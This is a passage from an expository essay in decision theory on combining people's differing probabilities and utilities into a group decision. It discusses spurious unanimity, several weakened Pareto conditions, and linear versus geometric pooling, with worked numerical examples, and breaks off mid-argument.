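### Deciding as one would with full information

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue against the ex ante Pareto principle using a case where everyone agrees on the odds. Two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa gives them one of two medicines. The first leaves both children with a considerable visual impairment, worth 0.8 on a scale where full sight is worth 1. The second gives one child full sight and leaves the other with a severe impairment, worth 0.65. Each child has an even chance of full sight, so the second medicine is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.65 = 0.825 to each of them. This is more than 0.8, so under the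 Pareto principle Teresa should choose the second medicine.

But Teresa cares about equality. If she knew which child would have the severe impairment, she would choose the equal medicine, because she thinks helping the worse-off child matters more than raising the total from 1.6 to 1.65. She doesn't know which child it would be, but her choice would be the same either way. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude she should choose the equal medicine now. By their "Principle of Full Information", someone who would rightly rank two options the same way in every state should rank them that way before knowing the state.

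Teresa could defend the gamble by telling each child's guardian that it was the best she could do for that child, given what she knew. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that approval based on ignorance justifies little. If Teresa knew that Bill would lose, she couldn't justify the gamble to him by saying that his guardian, who didn't know, had approved. A supporter of the ex ante Pareto principle might reply that when nobody knows who will lose, Teresa isn't knowingly sacrificing either child.

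That reply is somewhat persuasive for Adam and Bill, but less so for the two districts. The gamble with the medicine raises the children's total utility, so Teresa's objection depends on her concern for equality. The plant lowers the districts' total utility in both states, so a fully informed group that gave the districts equal weight would refuse it even if it cared nothing about equality.

Teresa could also believe, as Diamond did, that a fair chance is worth something in itself. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve would let her count the chance as part of each child's outcome, and she might then prefer the gamble in both states. Their principle still wouldn't settle the shared-harm case, because stakeholders with full information would use the system if it was going to work and not otherwise.

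### How to describe the people affected

Philosophers often state the ex ante Pareto principle in terms of each person's expected well-being. Anna Mahtani argued in 2017 that this is incomplete, because a person's expected well-being can depend on how one describes the person. Adam and Bill each expect 0.825 from the gamble. But "the child who will be unlucky" expects only 0.65, less than the 0.8 from the equal medicine, and this child is either Adam or Bill. So the gamble is better for everyone under one pair of descriptions but not under another. Similarly, "the district that the leak will reach" can expect −9 from the plant, whatever anyone believes about where the leak will go.

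*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* considers two ways to complete the principle. Under one of them, an option counts as better for everyone only if it is better under every acceptable way of describing the people. Neither the gamble nor the plant passes this test.

The weaker version of the principle requires only that an option be better for everyone under at least one way of describing them, which turns the principle into a version of utilitarianism. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two children, Adam and Bill, is "child number one" and which is "child number two". Each label is equally likely to refer to either child, so the expected utility under each label is the average of Adam's and Bill's utilities. An option with a higher expected total is therefore better for both "child number one" and "child number two". The paper rejects this version as uncharitable and favours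 the stricter test.

Mahtani's point is less damaging to a principle about preferences, the kind Mongin discusses. The district that the leak will reach also prefers the plant, whichever district it is, but only because it doesn't know that the leak will reach it. This again raises Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's question of how much weight such a preference deserves.

### Consent, trade and paternalism

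North and South could object that this is their risk to take, since both have accepted the plant and nobody else will suffer from it. The duellists could say the same. Gilboa and colleagues need not disagree, since their 2001 draft mentions a liberal view that society has no preferences about duels.

Consent is most convincing when only those who give it bear the loss. Each duellist risks only his own life, if we set aside his family. A district's consent is less straightforward, since a leak would also harm its children and any residents who opposed the plant. The firm could offer to compensate whichever district the leak hits, but that would change the gamble the districts are considering.

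The decision-maker's role also matters. Suppose Adam and Bill were adults and both asked for the gamble. According to Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, Teresa would not violate their autonomy by giving them the equal medicine, because autonomy covers only choices people have a right to make, and the medicine is hers to give. If both had instead hired her to look after their expected interests, she might have good reason to choose the gamble.

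In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force advised against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49. It judged that the expected burdens of screening slightly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman, even though screening would prevent some early deaths. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve agree that doctors acting for their patients shouldn't recommend a test that leaves each of them worse off in expectation. But they think public officials also owe something to the women who would end up worst off. So officials might have reason to take money from other services to make screening less burdensome, even if doing so made every woman slightly worse off in expectation.

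Critics of the Pareto principle can still accept trade and insurance between people whose beliefs differ, as long as the deal doesn't depend on that difference. Suppose a homeowner puts the probability of a fire at 1 in 500, while an insurer puts it at 1 in 1,000. The house is worth $100,000 and the premium is $250. The insurer expects to pay out $100 by its own estimate and $200 by the owner's, so it expects a profit either way. A fire would ruin the owner, who might be willing to pay $300 even at the insurer's lower estimate. Both would therefore still want the deal if they shared either estimate.

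Two investors might trade a share only because one expects its price to rise and the other expects it to fall. If they shared any one forecast, at least one of them would have no reason to trade. Their position is much like that of the duellists, though with less at stake.

One can reject spurious unanimity without condemning trade in general, but doing so limits what economists can claim for markets. Mongin complains that economists who say a new market raises welfare have shown only that everyone would prefer to have it. Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler argued in 1987 against welfare comparisons in a model of markets where people have different information and don't share initial probabilities. A regulator might still allow speculation for other reasons, for example because prices spread information.

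Another objection is that an observer who discounts people's beliefs is paternalistic. In the 2001 draft, Mary prefers coffee to tea and has to choose between two cups. She thinks the first cup contains coffee, but everyone else is convinced it contains tea. Nobody else cares which she takes, so under strong Pareto society must rank the first cup higher. Gilboa and colleagues reply that society may decline to have a view, but if it has one, it shouldn't base that view on a formal application of the Pareto principle.

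A society that ranked the second cup higher would replace Mary's belief with other people's. An official who rejects the plant doesn't replace anyone's belief, because the official doesn't need a view about where the leak will go.

The charge of paternalism is fairer when an official overrules people who have the same stakes and whose probability estimates all favour the same act. If the two stakeholders put the probability of failure at 0.01 and 0.08, both would want the system. A regulator who put it at 0.15 and refused the system would be replacing their judgement with its own. The refusal might be right if the regulator knew more than they did, but the argument from conflicting reasons wouldn't support it.

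### Levi's reply

Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish, who proved the two-person impossibility result in 1989, thought that a consensus should preserve every preference the parties share. The philosopher Isaac Levi replied in *Pareto unanimity and consensus* (1997), which first appeared in 1990. Stewart, in *Unanimous Consensus against AGM*, describes Levi's idea of a consensus as an agreement from which people can begin a joint inquiry without begging the question against anyone.

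If North and South wanted to investigate together where the leak will go, they would have to start by treating that question as open. It would then be odd to keep their shared preference for the plant, which they have only because each has already decided on an answer.

Hild (2001), in *The Instability of Robust Aggregation*, sets out Levi's "robust" method, which combines each person's probabilities with every person's utilities. For the plant, this gives four values:

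| | North's utilities | South's utilities |
|---|---|---|
| North's probabilities | 0.5 | −8.5 |
| South's probabilities | −8.5 | 0.5 |

If the Pareto principle applied only when all four favoured the plant, the group would be free to refuse it. In the shared-harm case, the stakeholders have the same utilities, so the method gives only their original values of 0.89 and −1.2.

Keeping the ordinary Pareto principle and letting each person hold a range of probabilities wouldn't be enough. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) cites a 2016 result by Eric Danan and colleagues about people whose preferences are incomplete because they hold such ranges. Society can respect their unanimous preferences and take everyone's tastes into account only if at least one probability distribution is in everyone's range. North and South would need ranges wide enough to overlap.

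Hild objects to Levi's method because its verdict can depend on how much detail a description includes. Suppose someone describes the plant as an outcome worth 0.5 to each district, without mentioning the leak. The districts then have no uncertainty to disagree about, so all four values are 0.5 and the group must prefer the plant. Once the description includes the leak, two of the values fall to −8.5, even though the plant and what each district expects from it haven't changed.

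Hild argues that a finer description can change the group's choice at any level of detail, because an apparently plain utility usually combines beliefs and utilities about finer possibilities. He proves that a robust method can avoid such changes only by reducing to ordinary ex ante aggregation, which uses only people's own expected utilities. Under conditions that include Pareto optimality, ever finer descriptions can keep reversing the group's choice indefinitely. Levi later traced his dispute with Seidenfeld and colleagues to the question of how far belief and value can be separated.

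This is also a problem for Mongin, since an agreement that looks genuine in a coarse description may prove spurious in a finer one. The description of the plant should clearly include the leak, because each district's support depends on where it thinks the leak will go. But in other cases, a group may not know whether a more detailed description would reveal a similar conflict.

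## Which unanimous preferences can a coherent group respect?

A group that wants to set aside spurious agreement must decide which agreements count. It is natural to start with agreements about gambles whose odds nobody disputes, because Harsanyi's theorem needed only those. In 2004 Gilboa and colleagues, who devised the duel example, proposed a Pareto condition that applies only to such gambles and proved that a coherent group can always satisfy it.

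Here, a lottery is an act for which all members agree on the probability of every outcome. The plant is not a lottery, since North and South disagree about where the leak will go, but it would be one if a fair coin decided where the leak went. The restricted Pareto condition applies only to lotteries, and requires the group to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is.

Suppose that the members and the group all maximise expected utility, and that the states divide finely enough. As before, person i has probabilities pᵢ and utilities uᵢ, and the group has p₀ and u₀. According to the theorem, the condition holds exactly when there are numbers v₁ to vₙ, adding up to 1, and numbers w₁ to wₙ such that

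p₀ = v₁p₁ + … + vₙpₙ

u₀ = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ

apart from a constant in the second formula that makes no difference. The v's are belief weights and the w's are welfare weights, and the two sets need not be related. With equal weights of both kinds, the group of two districts gives the leak a 0.5 probability of reaching South and values the plant at −4 in either state. It therefore refuses the plant, and the condition allows this.

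### How the proof works

The proof starts by listing, for each event, the probabilities that the members and the group give it. A theorem of Lyapunov's shows that if two lists belong to actual events, so does every list on the straight line between them. With a fair coin, for example, the event "the coin lands heads and E happens, or it lands tails and F happens" has a list halfway between those of E and F. Lyapunov's theorem guarantees such events even without a coin, as long as people can always split an event into less probable parts.

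Suppose that every member gives some event a probability of one half, but the group gives it 0.6. Suppose also that the group prefers outcome x to outcome y. One act yields x if the event happens and y if it doesn't, and another act does the reverse. Every member considers x and y equally likely under both acts, and is therefore indifferent between the acts. Both acts are lotteries, so the group must be indifferent as well. But the group prefers the first act, because it gives x a probability of 0.6 under that act and 0.4 under the other. The group must therefore give an event a probability of one half whenever all members do.

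It follows that the group's probability for any event depends only on the members' probabilities for it. For example, let E be failure in the shared-harm case, and let F be an unrelated event to which the stakeholders also give 0.01 and 0.20. The group must then give E and F the same probability, so it could not give E 0.08 and F 0.12.

| | Stakeholder 1 | Stakeholder 2 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
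| E happens | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| F does not happen | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Event halfway between them | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

By Lyapunov's theorem, an event with the probabilities in the last row exists. Both stakeholders give it probability one half but the group doesn't, which the previous step ruled out. So the group has to treat E and F alike.

The group's probability is thus a function of the list of members' probabilities, and Lyapunov's theorem implies that this function preserves mixtures. If one list lies 30 percent of the way from a second list to a third, the group's probability for the first lies 30 percent of the way from its probability for the second to its probability for the third. Since everyone gives an impossible event a probability of 0, the function must be a weighted sum. Everyone gives the event that includes all states a probability of 1, so the belief weights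 add up to 1.

For utilities, Lyapunov's theorem lets us divide the states into events to which every member assigns the same probabilities, with any values we choose, such as 0.3 and 0.7. The group also assigns these probabilities because its belief weights add up to 1. Every gamble with known odds therefore has a matching act, and applying Harsanyi's theorem to these acts gives the formula for u₀.

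Conversely, if both formulas hold, the group uses the same odds as its members for any lottery. If each member's expected gain from switching between two lotteries is zero, the weighted sum of these gains is also zero, so the group is indifferent between them.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't require every weight to be positive. A group that copies North's beliefs and tastes and ignores South satisfies the condition, with weights of 1 and 0. Gilboa and colleagues hope their result will keep leaders from excusing their neglect of the minority by claiming that everyone's preferences can't be combined. The result shows that they can be, but further conditions are needed to require a leader to combine them.

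Negative weights produce stranger results. Suppose that stakeholder 2 puts the probability of failure at 0.05 instead of 0.20. Using the system is then worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = 0.45 to stakeholder 2 and still 0.89 to stakeholder 1, so both want it. Belief weights of −1.25 and 2.25 add up to 1, but they put the group's probability of failure at −1.25 × 0.01 + 2.25 × 0.05 = 0.10. This is above the break-even probability of about 0.091, so the group declines a system that both stakeholders want, although they share the same tastes. (The weights must also keep every event's probability between 0 and 1, which limits such choices without excluding them.)

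A further condition, which Pivato and Tchouante call Dichotomous Pareto, prevents this. It applies to bets with the same two outcomes, when everyone ranks those outcomes the same way. If every member weakly prefers one such bet to another, the group must too. Both stakeholders think the probability of failure is below 0.06, so they would rather win a prize on a roulette result with a known probability of 0.06 than on failure. The group must share this preference, so it can't assign failure a probability of 0.10. In general, a coherent group satisfies Dichotomous Pareto exactly when its probability is a weighted average of the members' probabilities, with no negative weights.

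The assumption that states are finely divisible also matters. If the only states were "leak reaches North" and "leak reaches South", the districts would agree only on the probabilities of events that are certain or impossible. Every lottery would then yield a single outcome for sure, and the restricted condition would not limit the group's probability. In practice, a roulette wheel can provide the missing events, so this isn't a serious problem.

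### Agreeing on the odds by accident

A condition about agreed probabilities also determines how a group handles disputed ones. The proof shows this by constructing events whose probabilities are agreed from events whose probabilities are disputed. Both stakeholders give the halfway event in the table a probability of one half, even though stakeholder 2 thinks E is more likely, and the absence of F less likely, than stakeholder 1 does. Their disagreements cancel out, much as they do in spurious unanimity.

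Pivato and Tchouante give an example where an agreement of this kind misleads the group. In an urn version of it, someone draws a ball that may be red, blue, green or white. One person starts with a probability of 3/8 for red and 1/8 for white, then learns privately that the ball is red or white. This person then gives white a probability of (1/8) / (3/8 + 1/8) = 1/4. Another person starts with 3/10 for blue and 1/10 for white, learns that the ball is blue or white, and also ends up at 1/4.

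The two people agree on the probability of white, so a bet on white counts as a lottery, and under the theorem the group must give white a probability of 1/4. But their combined information rules out every colour except white. Pivato and Tchouante, following earlier work by Mongin and Pivato, call this complementary ignorance. They add that anyone who knew the two people's probabilities well enough to apply the condition could see which colours each had ruled out and deduce the ball's colour.

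A defender of the restricted condition could reply that people should share their evidence before pooling their probabilities. That would deal with this example, though the condition doesn't require it.

Pivato and Tchouante prefer to rely on events whose probabilities people agree on regardless of what they know. Two people may disagree about how much rain will fall tomorrow, but both will assign a probability very close to 1/10 to the sixth decimal place of an exact measurement being 3. The further out the digit, the closer both probabilities get to 1/10. Learning that the rainfall was between 10 and 20 millimetres would hardly change these probabilities. The mathematician Henri Poincaré used the same idea to explain why people can agree on the odds of a roulette wheel without understanding its mechanics.

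The "almost-objective" Pareto condition applies only to sequences of acts that depend on events whose probabilities the members nearly agree on in the limit. If everyone prefers one sequence to another in the limit, the group must not have the opposite preference. The condition makes the group's utility a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with no negative weights, but it doesn't restrict the group's probabilities.

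Pivato and Tchouante see this as an advantage. How to weigh people's interests is an ethical question and the probability that a leak will move south is a factual one, so they see no reason to settle both with one theorem. A group could therefore take its probability from a geological survey. But a group that adopted only the almost-objective condition could also put the system's probability of failure at 0.12 and reject the system, even though the stakeholders' estimates were 0.01 and 0.05.

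### Bets and shared risks

Many worthwhile agreements are between people who disagree about the odds. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) gives the example of Agnes, who needs $1 million to start a company that will be worth $10 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Agnes puts the probability of success at 0.9 but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry, an investor, puts it at 0.3 but offers to provide the money in exchange for half the profit. He stands to gain $4.5 million or lose $1 million, and since he doesn't mind risk, the deal suits him at any probability of success above 1/5.5, or about 0.18. Agnes has nothing to lose, so it suits her at any probability above zero.

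Like the homeowner and the insurer, Agnes and Barry would both still want the deal if they agreed on either Agnes's estimate or Barry's. But when two investors trade a share only because they disagree about its price, no single forecast would make both of them want to trade. The 2014 paper treats such trades as bets.

An act f no-betting Pareto dominates an act g only if everyone for whom f and g differ in some state prefers f by their own probabilities. All of them must also prefer f under at least one common probability function, which nobody needs to hold. Together, these two conditions are sufficient.

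For the plant, let q be the probability that the leak reaches South. Building the plant is then worth this much:

North: q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−9) = 10q − 9

South: (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−9) = 1 − 10q

North gains only if q is above 0.9, and South only if q is below 0.1. No single value of q meets both conditions, so the districts' agreement fails the test. The stakeholders estimate the probability of failure at 0.01 and 0.05. Their agreement on the system passes because they would still agree if they shared any estimate below 1/11.

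The 2014 paper also states the no-betting test in terms of welfare weights. A common probability exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the people concerned, f gives a higher weighted total than g in at least one state. The plant fails this test because, at equal weights, it gives −4 in both states. The same feature made the plant impossible to defend in the original conflict.

To apply the test, an official needs to know what people stand to gain or lose, but not what they believe. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, imagine an authority that approves a merger or a financial deal only if the parties can name a single probability function under which none of them loses. The authority would take their utility functions from a standard menu, and might assign a more cautious one to a pension fund than to a hedge fund.

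The test is lenient because even a far-fetched probability can satisfy it. The 2014 paper defends this leniency by arguing that if any party may be wrong, all of them may be, so the truth could lie outside the range of their estimates.

Yet a coherent group can't generally respect every no-betting improvement. The plant that shields North, from the earlier discussion of the impossibility, shows why. In this table, North's result comes before South's:

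| | Leak reaches North | Leak reaches South |
|---|---|---|
| No plant | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Plant that shields North | 0.1, +1 | 0.1, −9 |
| Ordinary plant | −9, +1 | +1, −9 |

Both districts prefer the shielding plant to no plant. This agreement passes the test because North gains for certain, so both would still prefer the shielding plant if North adopted South's probabilities. North prefers the ordinary plant to the shielding plant, because by its own probabilities it expects 0.5 instead of 0.1. This preference passes too, since the choice between the two plants affects only North. But a coherent ranking is transitive, so a group that respects both preferences must prefer the ordinary plant to no plant, which is the agreement the test was supposed to exclude.

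Gayer and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Suppose the outcomes can give people any combination of the utilities that each could get separately, and any mixture of these combinations. Then, whenever everyone prefers one act to another, a chain of no-betting improvements can lead from the less preferred act to the preferred one. A coherent group that respects each improvement in the chain must therefore respect every unanimous preference, so the original impossibility result applies again.

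However, they consider that assumption very strong. When trades only redistribute a fixed total in each state, no chain of this kind can turn a certain position into a bet. This protection doesn't cover the firm's offer to shield North, because the offer brings in resources from outside.

In the 2014 paper, Gilboa and colleagues see the no-betting test as a way to judge particular trades, not as a way to give society a complete ranking. They recommend the 2004 theorem for choices a country must make as a whole, such as whether to use nuclear power or go to war.

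### Trying out each other's beliefs

A stricter test requires that everyone would prefer the act whichever person's probabilities they used. Gayer and colleagues explain this test in terms of good faith, meaning that nobody should take part in a deal they believe is a mistake for someone else.

This is the same check as in Levi's method. Both the ordinary plant and the plant that shields North fail it, because South's expected value under North's probabilities is −8.5. The deal between Agnes and Barry passes, but a similar deal between another entrepreneur, Ada, and her investor, Babbage, would fail. Suppose Ada would have to work 16 hours a day for three years to have a chance of success, which she puts at 0.9 and Babbage puts at 0.3. He is happy to invest, but if Ada were his daughter, he would tell her not to do it.

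Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong proposed a closely related criterion in 2014, for a planner who suspects that people's beliefs are distorted but doesn't know the true probabilities. *Preference Aggregation with a Robust Pareto Criterion* (Li, 2022) describes this "belief-neutral" criterion as counting one option as better than another only if everyone gains under every weighted average of the members' probabilities. For a choice between two acts, this gives the same result as testing only the members' own probabilities. The system is worth 0.89 at a failure probability of 0.01 and 0.45 at 0.05, so at any probability in between, its value is between these two.

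In 2021, Antoine Billot and Xiangyu Qu turned the same idea into a condition on a group's ranking. Their belief-proof Pareto condition requires the group to respect any agreement that survives every such exchange of beliefs. A coherent group can do this without ignoring anyone. If each person gains under each person's probabilities, each also gains under any average of those probabilities, so any weighted total of their utilities rises too. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* proves the converse in a broader setting. If all members agree on how to rank at least one pair of outcomes, a coherent group satisfies the condition only if its probabilities are a weighted average of the members' probabilities and its utilities are a weighted sum of theirs, with no negative weights in either.

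In 2016, Eric Danan and colleagues had identified the same groups using a condition that seems weaker, common-taste Pareto. It applies only when everyone ranks the acts' possible outcomes, and mixtures of those outcomes, the same way. The belief-proof condition also covers agreements between people whose tastes differ somewhat, but a coherent group that respects common-taste agreements will respect those agreements too.

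The table below compares the conditions. "Accepts" means that the agreement passes the test, so the group must prefer the act. "Rejects" means that it fails, so the group may choose either way. "Silent" means that the condition doesn't cover acts of this kind. The last column uses failure probabilities of 0.01 and 0.05.

| Condition | Ordinary plant | Plant that shields North | System |
|---|---|---|---|
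| Ordinary Pareto | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Agreed probabilities (restricted Pareto) | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Almost-objective events | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| No-betting | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Approval under each person's belief | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Belief-neutral | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Belief-proof | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Common-taste | Silent | Silent | Accepts |

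A group can still reach a decision when a condition does not settle the choice. If the group satisfies the restricted Pareto condition and has no negative belief weights, it must assign failure a probability between 0.01 and 0.05. With positive welfare weights, it will then use the system. It will also refuse the ordinary plant, as before, unless the welfare weights are very unequal. Choosing the average and choosing the welfare weights are separate problems.

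### When people have no precise probability

So far we have assumed that everyone has an exact probability for every event, but many people would only give a rough range. Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that their test may be too narrow for such people. Leo Kurata and Kensei Nakamura show in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* that a kind of spurious unanimity can arise even when everyone has the same range.

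In their example, two politicians compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. In state A, the reform is worth 30 to the first politician and −70 to the second, and in state B these values are swapped. Both put the probability of state A between 0.2 and 0.8. Each judges one option to be at least as good as another only if its expected value is at least as high at every probability in that range. At 0.8, the first politician expects 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × (−70) = 10 from the reform, and at 0.2 the second also expects 10. So neither can judge the status quo to be at least as good as the reform.

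The two politicians also can't judge the reform to be at least as good as the status quo, since each expects −50 from it at the other end of the range. The ordinary Pareto principle therefore doesn't apply. But Kurata and Nakamura also consider the principle that if no member judges f to be at least as good as g, the group must not do so either. This would prevent the group from judging the status quo to be at least as good as the reform, even though the reform lowers the politicians' combined payoff by 40 in each state. Neither politician makes that judgment, but only because each relies on a different end of the range they share.

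Kurata and Nakamura prove that, if people's utilities are independent, a group that follows this mirror principle can give weight to several people only if they all hold the same exact probabilities. Otherwise, the group must follow a single person's tastes. This restriction comes specifically from imprecise beliefs. Kurata and Nakamura (2026) find in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* that when the odds are known and only tastes are imprecise, the same principle leads to weighted sums of utilities.

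Limiting the mirror principle to people with common tastes removes the dictator, but a coherent group still cannot always satisfy it. Suppose that both stakeholders put the system's probability of failure between 0.05 and 0.15. The system is worth 0.45 if the probability is 0.05 and −0.65 if it is 0.15, so neither stakeholder can say whether to use it. Under the principle, the group then may not judge either option at least as good as the other, but a group with a single probability must make such a judgment. If the stakeholders' ranges were instead 0.01 to 0.03 and 0.05 to 0.20, the group could satisfy the principle with any probability between 0.03 and 0.05.

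A group could give up coherence and keep its own range of probabilities, judging each act by its lowest expected utility in that range. Shiri Alon and Gabrielle Gayer showed in 2016 that such a group can respect agreements about lotteries and about which of two events is more likely. Li proposes a different criterion, under which the group must prefer f to g if the range contains a probability at which g is worse for everyone than f is at every probability in the range. Refusing the plant is worth 0 at every probability, while the plant is worth −4 to both districts at q = 0.5. Under Li's criterion, a group whose range includes 0.5 must refuse the plant, even though both districts want it.

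Li proves that a group of this cautious kind satisfies the criterion only if its range includes every weighted average of its members' estimates. When everyone has the same stakes, a group that satisfies it must therefore act on the most pessimistic estimate. With the stakeholders' original estimates of 0.01 and 0.20, the group values the system at −1.2 and refuses it. If a third stakeholder put the probability of failure at 0.5, the group would value the system at −4.5, however many others estimated 0.01.

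## How should differing probabilities be pooled?

Under the 2004 theorem, a group's probability is a weighted average of its members' probabilities. Statisticians also use a formula that multiplies the probabilities, and in the shared-harm case the two formulas lead to opposite decisions.

Both formulas give each member a belief weight, v₁ to vₙ. The weights are never negative, and they add up to 1. Linear pooling is the weighted average. Geometric pooling raises each member's probability for a state s to the power of that member's weight and multiplies the results, so the group's probability is

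p₀(s) = c × p₁(s)^v₁ × … × pₙ(s)^vₙ

When members disagree, these products add up to less than 1 over all the states, and the number c scales them up so they total 1. With two stakeholders and equal belief weights, each product is the square root of the two probabilities multiplied together.

| | System fails | System works |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Stakeholder 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
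| Linear pool | 0.105 | 0.895 |
| Square root of the product | 0.045 | 0.890 |
| Geometric pool | 0.048 | 0.952 |

As before, the linear pool makes the system worth −0.155 to each stakeholder, so the group refuses it. The geometric pool makes it worth 0.952 × 1 + 0.048 × (−10), or about 0.47, so the group uses it. The two calculations differ only in the pooling formula. The pools lead to opposite decisions as long as stakeholder 2's belief weight is between about 0.43 and 0.71.

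Stakeholder 1 puts the odds of failure at 1 to 99 and stakeholder 2 puts them at 1 to 4. The geometric mean of 99 and 4 is 19.9, so the geometric pool has odds of 1 to 19.9. This pool responds to proportional changes in the odds. If stakeholder 1 lowered the estimate from 0.01 to one in a million, the geometric pool would fall from 4.8 percent to 0.05 percent. The linear pool would fall only from 10.5 to 10 percent, because stakeholder 2's estimate of 0.20 contributes 0.10 by itself under equal weights. That is above the break-even probability, so a group using the linear pool refuses the system however safe stakeholder 1 thinks it is.

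Geometric pooling lets a member who is certain override everyone else. If stakeholder 1 puts the probability of failure at exactly 0 and has any positive belief weight, the group's probability is also 0, whatever the others think. If stakeholder 2 is at the same time certain of failure, every product is zero and the formula gives no answer. Linear pooling gives a zero only if every member with a positive belief weight does. For a group worried about rare harms, the geometric veto looks like a serious weakness, since members can claim without penalty that there is no risk.

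### Pooling before and after new evidence

Geometric pooling has a compensating advantage when new evidence arrives. Suppose both stakeholders see a test result that is nine times as likely if the system will work as if it will fail. Under Bayes's rule, the standard way to revise a probability, each divides their odds of failure by nine. Stakeholder 1's odds become 1 to 891, a probability of 0.11 percent, and stakeholder 2's become 1 to 36, or 2.70 percent.

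If the group averages these new estimates, it gets 1.41 percent, but if it applies Bayes's rule to its earlier average of 10.5 percent, it gets 1.29 percent. Geometric pooling gives 0.56 percent either way, because dividing everyone's odds by nine also divides the geometric mean of those odds by nine.

The two linear figures differ because updating an average changes the weight given to each stakeholder's estimate. Suppose the test result had a probability of 0.9 if the system would work and 0.1 if it would fail. Before the test, stakeholder 1 gave this result a probability of 0.892, and stakeholder 2 gave it 0.74. Updating the old average is equivalent to averaging their new estimates with weights of about 0.55 and 0.45, with the larger weight going to stakeholder 1, who had thought the result more likely. Averaging the new estimates directly gives each a weight of one half.

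Someone could defend the shift as a fair reward for better prediction. The group could keep it by pooling once and then updating only the pooled probability. But then two groups with the same members and evidence could hold different probabilities just because one pooled before the test and the other after it.

In this example both linear figures are far below the break-even probability, so the group uses the system either way. The order would affect its decision only if the result were between about 1.17 and 1.19 times as likely under success, which is a narrow range. The discrepancy does more damage in a version of the duel from Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*. The second man here doesn't mind dying, so he gives 0 to losing, while the first still gives it −5. Both give 1 to winning. There are three states:

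| | First man is stronger | Second man is stronger | Second man has a better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man's probability | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second man's probability | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Linear pool | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

At equal welfare weights, the group values the first man winning at 0.5 and the second man winning at −2. It gives each man a 0.5 probability of winning, so it values the duel at −0.75 and prefers no duel. Then everybody learns that the second man has no better weapon. If the group updates its own probabilities, they become 0.83 and 0.17, and the duel is worth about 0.08. If it instead averages the men's updated probabilities, it gets 0.72 and 0.28, and the duel is worth −0.19.

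A group that uses linear pooling could therefore plan to favour the duel if there is no better weapon, then drop the plan after learning that there is none. Dietrich notes that outsiders can exploit such a group by offering it a series of bets on which it is certain to lose overall. Geometric pooling gives the duel a value of about 0.01 in either order.

### Dietrich's theorem

Dietrich proves that this advantage belongs to geometric pooling alone, given some further conditions. The group and its members all maximise expected utility, and there is at least one state that no member rules out. The group's ranking must also satisfy three conditions:

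- **Dynamic rationality:** when everyone learns the same event, the group's new ranking is its old ranking updated on that event.
- **Minimal Pareto:** if all members assign the same probabilities to everything and are all indifferent between two acts, so is the group.
- **Continuity:** the group's ranking doesn't jump when the members' preferences change very slightly.

With three or more states, a rule for combining preferences meets these conditions if and only if it pools probabilities geometrically and makes the group's utility a weighted sum of the members' utilities. So a group can be rational both at a time and over time while still using Harsanyi's formula for welfare.

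The argument about probabilities uses three states, r, s and t. If everyone learns that the true state is s or t, each member's new probabilities depend only on the ratio between that member's old probabilities for s and t. Pooling the members' new probabilities must give the same result as updating the group's old ones, so the group's ratio is a function F of the members' ratios alone. Minimal Pareto helps to show that F is the same for every pair of states.

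For each member and for the group, the ratio of r to t equals the ratio of r to s times the ratio of s to t. If x and y are two lists of ratios, which we multiply member by member, it follows that

F(x × y) = F(x) × F(y)

The only continuous functions that do this are products of powers, x₁^v₁ × … × xₙ^vₙ, which give the geometric formula. The powers must add up to 1 because when all members hold the same probabilities, the group must hold them too.

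The proof for utilities starts with members who have identical probabilities. Minimal Pareto applies to them, so by Harsanyi's theorem the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions. Updating changes people's probabilities but not their utilities, and Dietrich shows that a short chain of updates connects any set of beliefs to a shared one. The group's utility function therefore stays the same when its members disagree.

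The theorem fails when there are exactly two states. Evidence that rules out one of them leaves everyone in agreement, so linear pooling also meets the theorem's condition. The shared-harm case has only two states, so the theorem doesn't apply to it unless the description includes the test result, which makes four. Evidence can also shift the odds without ruling out any listed state, as a radio forecast of rain does when the states are kinds of weather. Geometric pooling also handles such evidence consistently, but so do some other formulas.

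Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, derives the linear formula from different conditions. The main one applies when a person who was indifferent between all acts acquires preferences. If the group was indifferent between two acts, and the person's new beliefs give each act's possible outcomes the same probabilities as the group's beliefs did, the group must then rank the two acts as this person does. With five more conditions, including equal treatment of everyone, the group's probability must be the unweighted average of the probabilities of all members who aren't completely indifferent. The proof needs at least three people and excludes groups whose members all have identical or exactly opposed tastes, so it doesn't cover the shared-harm case either.

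Dietrich conjectures that a rule can't combine consistent updating with the restricted Pareto condition of 2004 unless it copies one member's probabilities. A group therefore probably has to choose between them. Consistent updating matters little to a committee that makes one decision and disbands, but a lot to one that will monitor a system for years.

### How finely to divide the states

Linear pooling has an advantage of its own, which Dietrich acknowledges. The pooled probability of an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event, so it doesn't matter how finely a description divides the states. With geometric pooling it can matter a great deal. Suppose that the system has a backup, and that the stakeholders disagree about whether it will be needed:

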